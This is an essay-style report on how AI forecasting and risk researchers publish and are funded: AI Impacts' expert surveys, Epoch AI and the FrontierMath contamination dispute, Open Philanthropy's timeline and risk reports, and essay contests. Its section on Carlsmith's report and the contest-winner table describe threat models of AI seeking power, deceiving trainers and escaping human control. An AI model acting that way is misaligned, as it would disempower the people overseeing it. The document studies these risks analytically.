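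AI Impacts published the second survey as a blog post, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which gave the date in the last column as 2059. Grace later called the post terse and thought this might be one reason people underestimated the survey's methods. For the third survey, the team went back to writing a paper. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results about three months after the last answers came in. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in October 2025, 21 months after the preprint, and also covers the 2022 survey.

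Journal reviewers had plenty to examine in the surveys. In 2023 the team wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. According to the AI Impacts wiki, 18,459 of the 20,066 addresses worked, and 15 per cent of the people at those addresses replied. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a milestone being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. For example, if one person's curve gives an 80 per cent chance by 2040 and another's gives 20 per cent, the average is 50 per cent.

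The wording of the questions made a big difference to the forecasts. People asked for years put a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues reported both gaps and said they did not know what caused the second.

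The figures on extinction drew more criticism. In 2023 the median answer was a 5 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the version of the question, that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The article also linked the survey to effective altruism.

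Grace had a good answer to the common suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5 per cent. But everyone read the same questions, so these answers can't show whether the wording raised the estimates. Grace mentions an earlier study by other researchers in which some people saw examples of rare events, such as dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower. She says that, as far as she knows, this has happened only once, and that researchers who have thought most about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. She advises treating all the forecasts as rough estimates.

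She also thought it unlikely that the team had shaped the survey to please its funders. Money for this kind of work had been easy to find, and much of it went to respondents, who received $50 each to raise the response rate. That is a reasonable reply to the charge of deliberate bias, but a funder and a researcher who already agree that extinction is a serious possibility may both find it natural to ask about it without any pressure.

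### Why the surveys became papers

In her FAQ, Grace addressed whether the survey was low-quality research that could not get into a journal. She answered that the nearly identical 2016 survey had passed peer review, so reviewers had in effect already approved the method. She wrote that publication was "costly and slow" and that people were much more interested in the results early on. The team therefore reached readers through preprints and blog posts, and journal publication helped it answer critics later.

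The surveys needed the credibility of formal publication more than the web pages did. Journalists quoted them as the opinion of the AI research profession, so anyone who disliked the results had a reason to attack the sampling. Many of the potential critics were AI researchers, who are used to judging work by where it was published. Survey answers also don't change once collected, so the authors lose little by publishing an analysis they can't easily revise, whereas the penicillin page was useful because they could keep changing it.

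Co-authors may also have influenced the choice to publish in journals. The 2016 paper had authors at Oxford and Yale, and the 2025 article at Bonn and Oxford. People in university posts gain more from a journal article than Grace does, though none of them seems to have said that this was the deciding reason.

In 2024 Grace and Nathan Young put ten arguments that AI is an existential risk on the AI Impacts wiki, then tested arguments of this kind on 500 people. They called part of this work "a casual little survey" and reported it on the AI Impacts blog. The group had the same general funding for this quick test of public opinion as for its large study of experts, which it published as a paper.

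The 2023 survey was reanalyzed as well as peer reviewed. In December 2024, ten months before the journal article, Ben Weinstein-Raun announced a new report in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The report was by Tom Adamczewski, who had improved on the original analysis and released code that anyone could use to run their own. Reviewers seldom recalculate a paper's results, so in this respect Adamczewski's work was a more thorough check than most journals provide. But it appeared on AI Impacts' own site, and it would not be an independent check until outsiders used the code.

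AI Impacts collected the answers to the fourth survey in December 2024, and the FAQ of October 2025 said the results were coming soon. They came out in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The wait was again 21 months. This somewhat weakens Grace's complaint about slow journals, since the group could have posted a preprint at any time.

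By then the median answer to the general question about extinction or a similar loss of power had risen from 5 to 10 per cent. Portfolio also reports a sampling problem that the authors pointed out. They find experts through papers at academic venues, where the leading AI companies now publish less. The survey therefore probably includes too few of those companies' researchers, some of whom are among the people who know most about current models.

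### AI Impacts today

AI Impacts now lists Grace as its only researcher, along with two support staff, and gives its home as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An earlier version of its website listed two more researchers, Jeffrey Heninger and Rick Korzekwa, who was also the director. Both are now on its list of 18 past contributors, as are McCaslin and the LTFF's Asya Bergal.

The blog published nothing between mid-December 2024 and the end of October 2025. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant from 2023 should have run out at about that time, which may explain the smaller staff. The fourth survey shows that the group is still active, but one researcher cannot keep a large library of pages up to date. Many pages may end up unrevised, like published journal articles, even though they never went through review.

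### Epoch AI's growth

Epoch AI began as a volunteer project in 2021, when Jaime Sevilla, then a doctoral student, and a few others started recording the size of well-known machine learning systems and how much computation it took to train them. They posted early results on LessWrong. In 2022 they presented a paper on a larger dataset, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, at an academic conference on neural networks. They were already publishing both on a forum and at a peer-reviewed venue when Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Epoch AI.

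Epoch AI's first grant from the funder now called Coefficient Giving, in June 2022, was for $1.96 million. AI Impacts received $364,893 in the same month, and its six grants total less than Epoch's first. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists everything the group has received from Coefficient Giving since then.

| Year | Total from Coefficient Giving | Amount for a named purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,960,000 | None |
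| 2023 | $7,111,123 | None |
| 2024 | $4,132,488 | None |
| 2025 | $8,570,000 | $70,000 to improve the FrontierMath benchmark |
| 2026 | $26,072,096 | $2,740,000 for a data centre tracker, $600,000 for computing |
| Total | $47,845,707 | $3,410,000 |

A single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 accounts for almost half of Epoch's total. About 93 per cent of Epoch's money came without a named purpose, compared with 77 per cent for AI Impacts. Epoch therefore had even more freedom than AI Impacts to decide what to publish, and it had about thirty times as much money.

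Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. The other donations Epoch lists with amounts total about $2.2 million, including $646,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $600,000 directly from Jaan Tallinn, so Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 96 per cent of the money. General support makes it hard for a funder to interfere with a particular report, but a group with one dominant donor has to consider whether that donor will renew its funding.

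Epoch also earns money from contracts. Its clients and partners have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the UK government, the EU's AI Office and investment firms. The group says it looks for partners who make important decisions about AI, prioritises work it can publish, and considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidise rich companies, and puts any profit into its research. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a modest financial interest in the industry it measures.

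### Papers, datasets and essays

Epoch has kept writing papers for conferences. *Will We Run Out of Data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, estimates when AI developers will use up the stock of human-written text. It was published at a leading machine learning conference in 2024. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, measures how quickly better methods reduce the computation that a language model needs. It was published at another conference the same year. Both papers rely on statistical models that other specialists can test, and they directly address questions that machine learning researchers and economists of technology study.

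The datasets serve a wider group. A ministry official who wants to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation needs to know how many developers the rule would affect. Epoch gives this as an example of what it can estimate without recommending the rule. Journalists and investors can look up a chart without reading a paper. The data need constant additions, because a list of the largest AI models or data centres is out of date within months. A journal could publish the method for building such a list but could hardly publish the list itself.

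Like AI Impacts' library, these are web pages that their authors keep revising. The format has worked much better at Epoch, and the obvious reason is that Epoch can pay people to update the pages. Coefficient Giving granted $2.74 million for the data centre tracker alone, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts in seven years. Epoch's subjects also help, because adding a new chip or data centre to a table is easier than fitting a new argument about sudden progress into a tree of questions.

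Epoch AI's newsletter is for people who follow AI closely and want an argument they can read in one sitting. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is a typical essay, written informally and in the first person, that looks back at a survey of predictions about AI progress in 2025. Epoch collaborated on it with AI Digest, which ran the survey, and the AI Futures Project, which has published well-known forecasts of its own. The people from the AI Futures Project knew the subject, but they also had an interest in how the forecasts looked. An essay like this loses most of its value if it appears a year late, so peer review would be a poor fit even if a journal would publish it.

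Epoch's general grants paid for papers, datasets and essays. AI Impacts' general grants similarly paid for web pages while Grace was preparing surveys for a journal. In both groups, large studies with a definite method tended to become papers, while work that needed frequent changes or quick publication went online. Open Philanthropy's funding let the groups choose where to publish, but the kind of work influenced that choice more than the funding did.

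### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch's most serious problem with trust concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark (a set of test problems for comparing AI models) that it released in November 2024. FrontierMath consisted of hundreds of new mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, and the leading models of the time could solve fewer than 2 per cent of them. Epoch kept almost all of the problems private, because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without being good at mathematics.

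On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch published a new version of its paper that acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark for the first time. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many people who had worked on the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Some of the mathematicians might have refused to help a company test its own models, or asked for more money.

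Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied in the comments that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train its models on them.

Epoch then published a fuller explanation, disclosing that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch also promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and data access before they started work.

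The 50 problems can be used to check whether a model has trained on the answers. If it does much better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on equally difficult ones whose solutions OpenAI lacks, it may have done so. But with only 50 problems, a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would usually score anywhere between about 13 and 37 per cent by luck alone, so the test could expose heavy cheating but would probably miss a slight advantage.

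When Epoch tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent, far below OpenAI's figure. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI had misused the problems, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably allowed its model more computation, and Epoch used a newer version of the benchmark.

Disclosure was a weak check because it came six weeks after the announcement it should have accompanied, and until then readers could not have known to ask about OpenAI's role. Peer review might not have helped, since journals usually rely on authors to declare their own funding, and a secret contract would have stopped Epoch from doing so honestly. An insider raised the problem on a public forum, and the comments there led to an explanation within days.

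On its funding page, Epoch AI now promises to disclose research sponsorship by industry and data access agreements with industry, the two things FrontierMath's contributors had not known about. The page lists OpenAI's part in developing the benchmark and two further engagements with OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. It also lists $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve the benchmark. The page gives amounts for most donations but not for contracts, so readers can't tell how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI.

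## Open Philanthropy's own reports and essay contests

Open Philanthropy funded writing by grantees such as AI Impacts and Epoch AI, but its own staff also wrote about AI. In 2020 and 2021, Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson each wrote a long report on the subject while working there. As salaried employees, they weren't independent writers. Their most important reader was Open Philanthropy itself, which had to decide how much to spend on AI and how urgently. Two later essay contests offered money to outsiders who could change a funder's mind.

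Karnofsky (2016) wrote that philanthropy depends on many judgement calls, and that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a lot of weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. He thought it would help if staff discussed in public how those views had changed. Outsiders had good reason to be interested because of Open Philanthropy's wealth, which Scott Alexander put at $20 billion in *Biological Anchors*. Alexander thought the organisation probably held most of the money in AI safety.

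### Ajeya Cotra on when AI will transform the economy

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Cotra to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she took to mean that the world economy would grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year instead of 2 or 3. The date matters to funders because one that expects transformative AI in ten years should support people who can act now, while one that expects it in sixty can afford to pay for doctorates.

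Cotra compared the computation needed to train such a system with the computation developers could afford. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would take, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. One started from the computation a human brain does while growing up, and the highest counted all the computation animal brains have done over the course of evolution. Assuming the methods of 2020, her middle estimates ranged from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

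She then weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she reserved 10 per cent of the weight for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

Cotra released the work on LessWrong as *Draft report on AI timelines*. It was more than 200 pages long with appendices, and Open Philanthropy called it informal. Critics responded on forums and blogs over the next two years. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the anchors had nothing to do with how anyone would build AI. He also thought her dates were too late, because he expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that a model with so many parts could depend on just one or two numbers, and that some of those were rough guesses.

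Karnofsky (2021), a leader of Open Philanthropy, replied to critics in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses they had pointed out but still found the method useful. That is a reasonable position for a funder, which may only need to know whether AI could plausibly arrive within a few decades. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. Yudkowsky believes his critique had almost no effect on Open Philanthropy.

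### Reasoning transparency

Open Philanthropy's advice for this kind of writing appears in *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), by its researcher Luke Muehlhauser. He told authors to open with a summary that links to the details, identify the considerations that matter most to the conclusion, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. The support might be a thorough literature review, a quick skim, one expert's word or a hunch. Journal articles cite their sources but seldom show how closely the author read them, which is useful to know when deciding whether to spend money based on the conclusion.

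Cotra estimated that better methods halve the computation a task requires every two or three years, a trend known as algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had done very little research on the subject and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. Her chief source covered six image-recognition systems and found a halving time of about 16 months. The only other study she knew of was an older one by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Cotra had not examined it in detail and relied on Paul Christiano's summary, which gave 13 to 36 months.

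She then chose slower rates, with halving times of two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark, but not yet at making a transformative system cheaper to train. She expected many readers to want different figures and said some would adjust in the other direction.

Cotra's estimate of how fast training methods would improve turned out to be her worst. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares it with later figures from Epoch AI. Cotra estimated an improvement of about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch's figure is 200 per cent. Over ten years, the first rate makes training about 14 times more efficient, and the second about 59,000 times. The rate in her main source was also too low, since halving the compute needed every 16 months is an improvement of only 68 per cent a year.

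Cotra also underestimated the growth of computing power, though by much less. Her assumptions together implied that effective computation (computing power adjusted for better methods) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. If a transformative system needs 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 100 billion times what GPT-3 took, developers would get there in about 20 years at the slower rate and about 11 at the faster one. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model, which gave a date of 2030.

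Cotra's openness about the weakness of her forecast of algorithmic progress helped her critics. Nostalgebraist warned that her results depended on how far one trusted this forecast. He approved of her openness about how she had spent her time, but complained that she had spent it on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who had two more years of data, argued that methods would improve faster than she assumed. Her caveat did not make the estimate any stronger, and her median of 2050 was repeated much more widely than the caveat. A good journal reviewer might have asked her to do more work on this part, or might have accepted the estimate because there was so little other research to compare it with.

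### Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI

Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems will seek power, escape human control and ruin humanity's future. A funder choosing between AI and other dangers needs at least a rough estimate of this risk. His draft report, released in April 2021, divides the catastrophe into six steps and gives the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

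| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Developers are able to build AI that can plan and act with advanced skills | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
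| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six steps | about 5% |

Open Philanthropy commissioned more reviews of Carlsmith's report than most journals would. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects comments from twelve people, two of them anonymous, with a table of their probabilities and main objections. The reviewers included the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An academic economist also wrote a review but did not want it made public in this form. In 2023 Carlsmith added reviews by superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

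Soares thought the risk was much higher. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any job a person can, at about 85 per cent by 2070. He also objected to Carlsmith's structure, in which disaster happens only if every step in a sequence goes wrong. Soares thought it might be more natural to picture many separate routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. Another reviewer similarly noted that Carlsmith had asked how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked what would have to go right for humanity to reach safety.

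Small differences in the estimates compound because the total is their product. If each of the first five estimates were ten points higher and the last were 100 per cent, the total would be about 13 per cent instead of 5. Someone who sets every estimate slightly too low will therefore get a total that is far too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

Anyone can read this argument in full, unlike most journal reviews, because Soares (2021) published *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* with Carlsmith's replies included. However, the funder picked the reviewers, and none of them could block the report's publication. Carlsmith kept his six steps but raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent about a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report. The reviewers may have persuaded him, but the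 many developments in AI that year may also have influenced him.

Carlsmith also wrote a shorter version of his report, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, which Open Philanthropy lists among its staff's key writings under 2023. Oxford University Press published it in 2025 as a chapter in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad, who had reviewed the original report for Open Philanthropy, was one of the book's editors. In his academic paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he classes the original report and Cotra's as policy reports and lists academic papers separately.

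### Tom Davidson on explosive growth

Cotra's definition of transformative AI assumed that the world economy could grow ten times faster than it does now. Many economists would find that absurd, and if they were right, Open Philanthropy might be spending too much on AI compared with its other causes. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined whether growth could exceed 30 per cent a year by 2100, which would double the economy in less than three years.

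Davidson based his argument on the last 10,000 years, over which economic growth has sped up enormously. For most of that time, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more output. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could replace workers might restore it, because a richer economy could build more AI. Davidson thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would drive explosive growth this century, and at least a 25 per cent chance that by 2100 the economy would instead take about 50 years to double.

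Open Philanthropy published the report on its own website and asked specialists to review drafts. One reviewer, the economist Benjamin Jones, found it balanced and thought-provoking. His comments and his discussion of them with Davidson are public.

Jones was a good choice because he had helped to develop the main economic objection to explosive growth, in a 2017 paper with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. They argued that growth is limited by the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of all work free, but everything still depends on the last tenth, which needs people. Even if everybody moves to that last tenth, output can rise only tenfold until more of the work is automated. Explosive growth therefore depends more on whether AI can do practically everything than on how well it does most things.

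Davidson's report also started a line of research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, set out to build on his analysis and reviewed the arguments on both sides. Open Philanthropy, which employed Davidson, also funded this project. Davidson, who later moved to the research group Forethought, gave Erdil and Besiroglu feedback. The arrangement had the advantage that everyone involved knew the subject, but it also favored the funder's question over others that economists might have chosen.

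### The Future Fund offers up to $1.5 million

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a charity funded with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for three claims about AI and offered outsiders prizes for changing them. The prizes ranged from $15,000 to $1.5 million (Future Fund 2022). An analysis that moved one of the estimates to a threshold in the fund's table would earn $500,000.

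| Claim | Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control of AGI and goes extinct or loses most of its potential, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

Entrants had to publish on the EA Forum, LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, or post a link there. None of the grants to McCaslin, AI Impacts or Epoch AI had a similar condition. An economist could have sent the same analysis to a journal, but that would have taken longer than the contest, and most academics will never earn half a million dollars from a paper.

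One commenter who worked in the field wasn't excited by the contest because it rewarded arguments about how likely a disaster was and offered nothing for ideas on preventing one. Raising the fund's estimate from 15 to 35 per cent might change its budget, but someone would still have to find useful work to fund.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Readers in the EA Forum discussion *Question just to double-check* wondered whether anyone would still judge the entries to the fund's essay contest. One had already asked Karnofsky if Open Philanthropy would take over. Another replied that the fund had made promises to many projects at least as deserving as the prize.

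### Open Philanthropy's contest of 2023

Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest with much smaller prizes. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) announced it on 10 March. The contest was partly meant to encourage people who had begun essays for the Future Fund to share them. Entrants could estimate either the probability of AGI by January 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from humanity losing control of AGI, if AGI arrived by 2070. The contest offered two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, for a total of $225,000.

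The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, some from its global health side. Open Philanthropy (2023) kept their names secret so that entrants could not tailor essays to one judge's beliefs, but told entrants that its published work on AI, including that of Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, broadly represented the panel's views. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent for AGI by 2043 and from about 5 to 50 per cent for catastrophe. The ends of the first range match the Future Fund's two thresholds. An essay that moved the Future Fund's estimate from 20 to 45 per cent would have earned $500,000, although at least one judge on this panel already put the probability at about 45 per cent.

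A first panel, which didn't see the authors' names, checked that each essay was a serious entry. The judges then chose at least 24 finalists and, from those, the winners. Two-thirds of the assessment depended on whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on whether it clarified the concepts. Open Philanthropy "strongly" encouraged authors to post on the EA Forum or LessWrong but didn't require it. Schukraft, who ran the contest with Favaloro, explained that the essays might be valuable to people outside Open Philanthropy too. Open Philanthropy also warned that it would find essays over 5,000 words harder to engage with.

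The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed the six that won.

| Winner | Prize | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape control |
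| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI is very unlikely to deceive its trainers by default |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past events give a starting estimate of the risk |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Allowing properly for uncertainty makes the risk look smaller |

A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for an earlier tournament in which superforecasters and AI specialists debated existential risks. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't originally funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

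Readers wanted to know whether any judge had changed their mind. Schukraft replied under the EA Forum announcement that the winning essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton", but he gave no before-and-after figures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that outsiders could not tell which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had rejected, so most of the effort would probably be wasted. The Future Fund's design was crude, but it did specify which numbers an essay had to shift.

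Commenters also scrutinized the winning essays much as journal reviewers would have done before publication. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow had argued that people who expect to be rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so interest rates should be high if investors expected AGI. Matthew Barnett replied that investors might save more if they hoped for longer lives or feared missing out on huge gains, which would push rates down. Mowshowitz had written a rebuttal months earlier and regretted not entering it in the contest. Ted Sanders, another entrant, defended the essay, saying that investors have a lot of money at stake and their opinion is some evidence.

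Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI pointed out a more technical problem with Bates's essay, which treated people's estimates for the different steps to catastrophe as independent. In practice, someone who thinks one step is likely tends to think the next is likely too, and mixing different people's answers hides this.

Another commenter on the launch announcement thought many social scientists would expect a contest judged by insiders to confirm what the group already believed. Others replied that Open Philanthropy was trying to improve its own decisions and was the best judge of what had helped. That is true of the essays it found persuasive, but a funder with a blind spot may not recognise an essay that points it out.

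### What Open Philanthropy used to believe

In December 2025 this worry became the subject of a long argument. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) invited people to refute his view, which he had been sharing in private, that two mistaken beliefs had controlled Open Philanthropy's money before ChatGPT came out in November 2022: that AGI was probably 30 or more years away, and that the chance of AI destroying humanity's future was below 10 per cent. His main examples were Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports.

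Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the views in the two reports would decide MIRI's chances of funding, and that MIRI should address those premises. If other applicants heard the same, writers had a strong reason to start from the funder's numbers. Yudkowsky wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial grants or publicity, not just that staff had been free to disagree in discussion.

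Replies to the LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* partly supported him. A researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that in about 2020 its typical views were roughly 30 years and 10 per cent. But when this researcher once asked an Open Philanthropy employee for their opinion, the employee refused to give it for fear that grantees would adapt their views to the funder's, which the researcher found frustrating. The precaution was sensible, but it can't have had much effect on subjects where Open Philanthropy had already published a 200-page report.

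Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, replied that the median date had not determined the spending. He thought a 10 to 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action, and he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. Another commenter quoted his 2016 statement that a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2036 was important to his giving AI such a high priority. Grants for technical research may not have depended much on the median, since people who think AGI will probably come late can still decide that preparing for an early arrival matters most.

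On the EA Forum, Toby Ord contradicted the part of the charge about Oxford, that people there generally expected AGI to be 30 years away. In 2017 he had asked eight people at the university's Future of Humanity Institute for their own AGI timelines, without showing them each other's answers. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. These answers refute the claim about Oxford, but Ord's colleagues did not decide Open Philanthropy's grants.

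Open Philanthropy's published reports may have given an incomplete picture of its advisers' views. A commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the organization, who took short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy. They feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also learning that it was dangerous. If so, a writer who relied on the reports to please the funder would have been adapting to views that some of its advisers didn't hold.

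Davidson's next report, which suggested shorter timelines, came out two months after ChatGPT, and a suspicious reader could take the timing as a sign that it had been suppressed. An engineer who worked on the report replied that the basic argument had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. Davidson had spent the following year adding features, answering feedback and checking how robust the results were. According to the researcher from Berkeley, the expert reviews alone were a significant and slow part of such projects. This is a convincing defence against the charge of suppression, but it also means that a funder's own review can be about as slow as a journal's.

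Yudkowsky thought the 2023 contest showed the bias most clearly. He wrote that anyone could have predicted Open Philanthropy would give all the money to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. Schukraft had already offered an innocent explanation, that the judges wanted the best challenges to their views and so naturally picked people less worried than themselves. But the judges' estimates of the chance of catastrophe ran from 5 to 50 per cent, so entries arguing for higher risk could have challenged them just as well. If half the strong entries had argued for more worry and the judges had picked at random, all six winners would have argued for less worry in only about one contest in 64.

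The strong entries may not have been evenly split, since people who were very worried may have seen less need to argue with a funder already spending heavily on the problem. Some of them did enter, however. A reader's list of overlooked essays included Hobbhahn's case for shorter timelines, which had received only one comment and which made the criticism of Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress that later proved correct. Counting how many of the 135 essays argued in each direction would show whether the judges or the entrants caused the imbalance.

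Yudkowsky suspected that professional forecasters had also guessed what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. The evidence for this is weaker. In 2022 superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra's report had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025. A commenter argued that the superforecasters would have given much higher numbers if they had been trying to please the funder. Yudkowsky partly accepted this and said they might have been honestly wrong.

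Open Philanthropy influenced the terms of the debate, but none of this shows that it dictated anyone's conclusions. Entrants who wanted the prize had to argue about dates and probabilities, and many people who disagreed with Cotra still used her model to do it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, changed the numbers he thought were wrong in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked what use the method was if it could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, and suggested that people chose the inputs that matched their intuitions. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this, but said that working with the model had changed his own intuitions.

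## The Future of Humanity Institute and Forethought: similar work inside and outside a university

Tom Davidson later left Open Philanthropy and helped found Forethought, a research group in Oxford with no formal connection to the university. Two of his early colleagues there, Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was part of the university from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The two groups asked many of the same questions, such as how AI could endanger humanity and what a good long-term future would look like, and both depended heavily on philanthropy. Comparing them gives a rough idea of how being part of a university affects what researchers publish and where.

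### What Oxford required

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI with a small share of a very large gift to Oxford from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who wrote about the future. That share was enough to pay a few people for three years. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, gives the main sums that followed in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased.

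| Years | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School (Martin's gift) | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million |
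| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Some of FHI's early funding was for research on specific subjects. An EU project paid for research on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, and Amlin funded work on whether insurers were creating a new danger by all relying on the same imperfect catastrophe models. Sandberg thought the insurance work was useful but not a natural fit for FHI. He also quotes a LessWrong comment in which someone at the institute blamed its scattered output on a shortage of private money, which meant FHI had to chase academic grants and then do the less relevant work they paid for.

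Nobody at FHI had to teach, and Oxford influenced the institute mainly through hiring. Academics from outside the institute sat on the appointment panels and expected candidates to have produced work that the panel could understand. Sandberg writes that it was impossible to hire people who had not taken a conventional academic route, and nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. A writer known only for posts on LessWrong would have had little chance of being hired, even if Bostrom thought the posts were very good.

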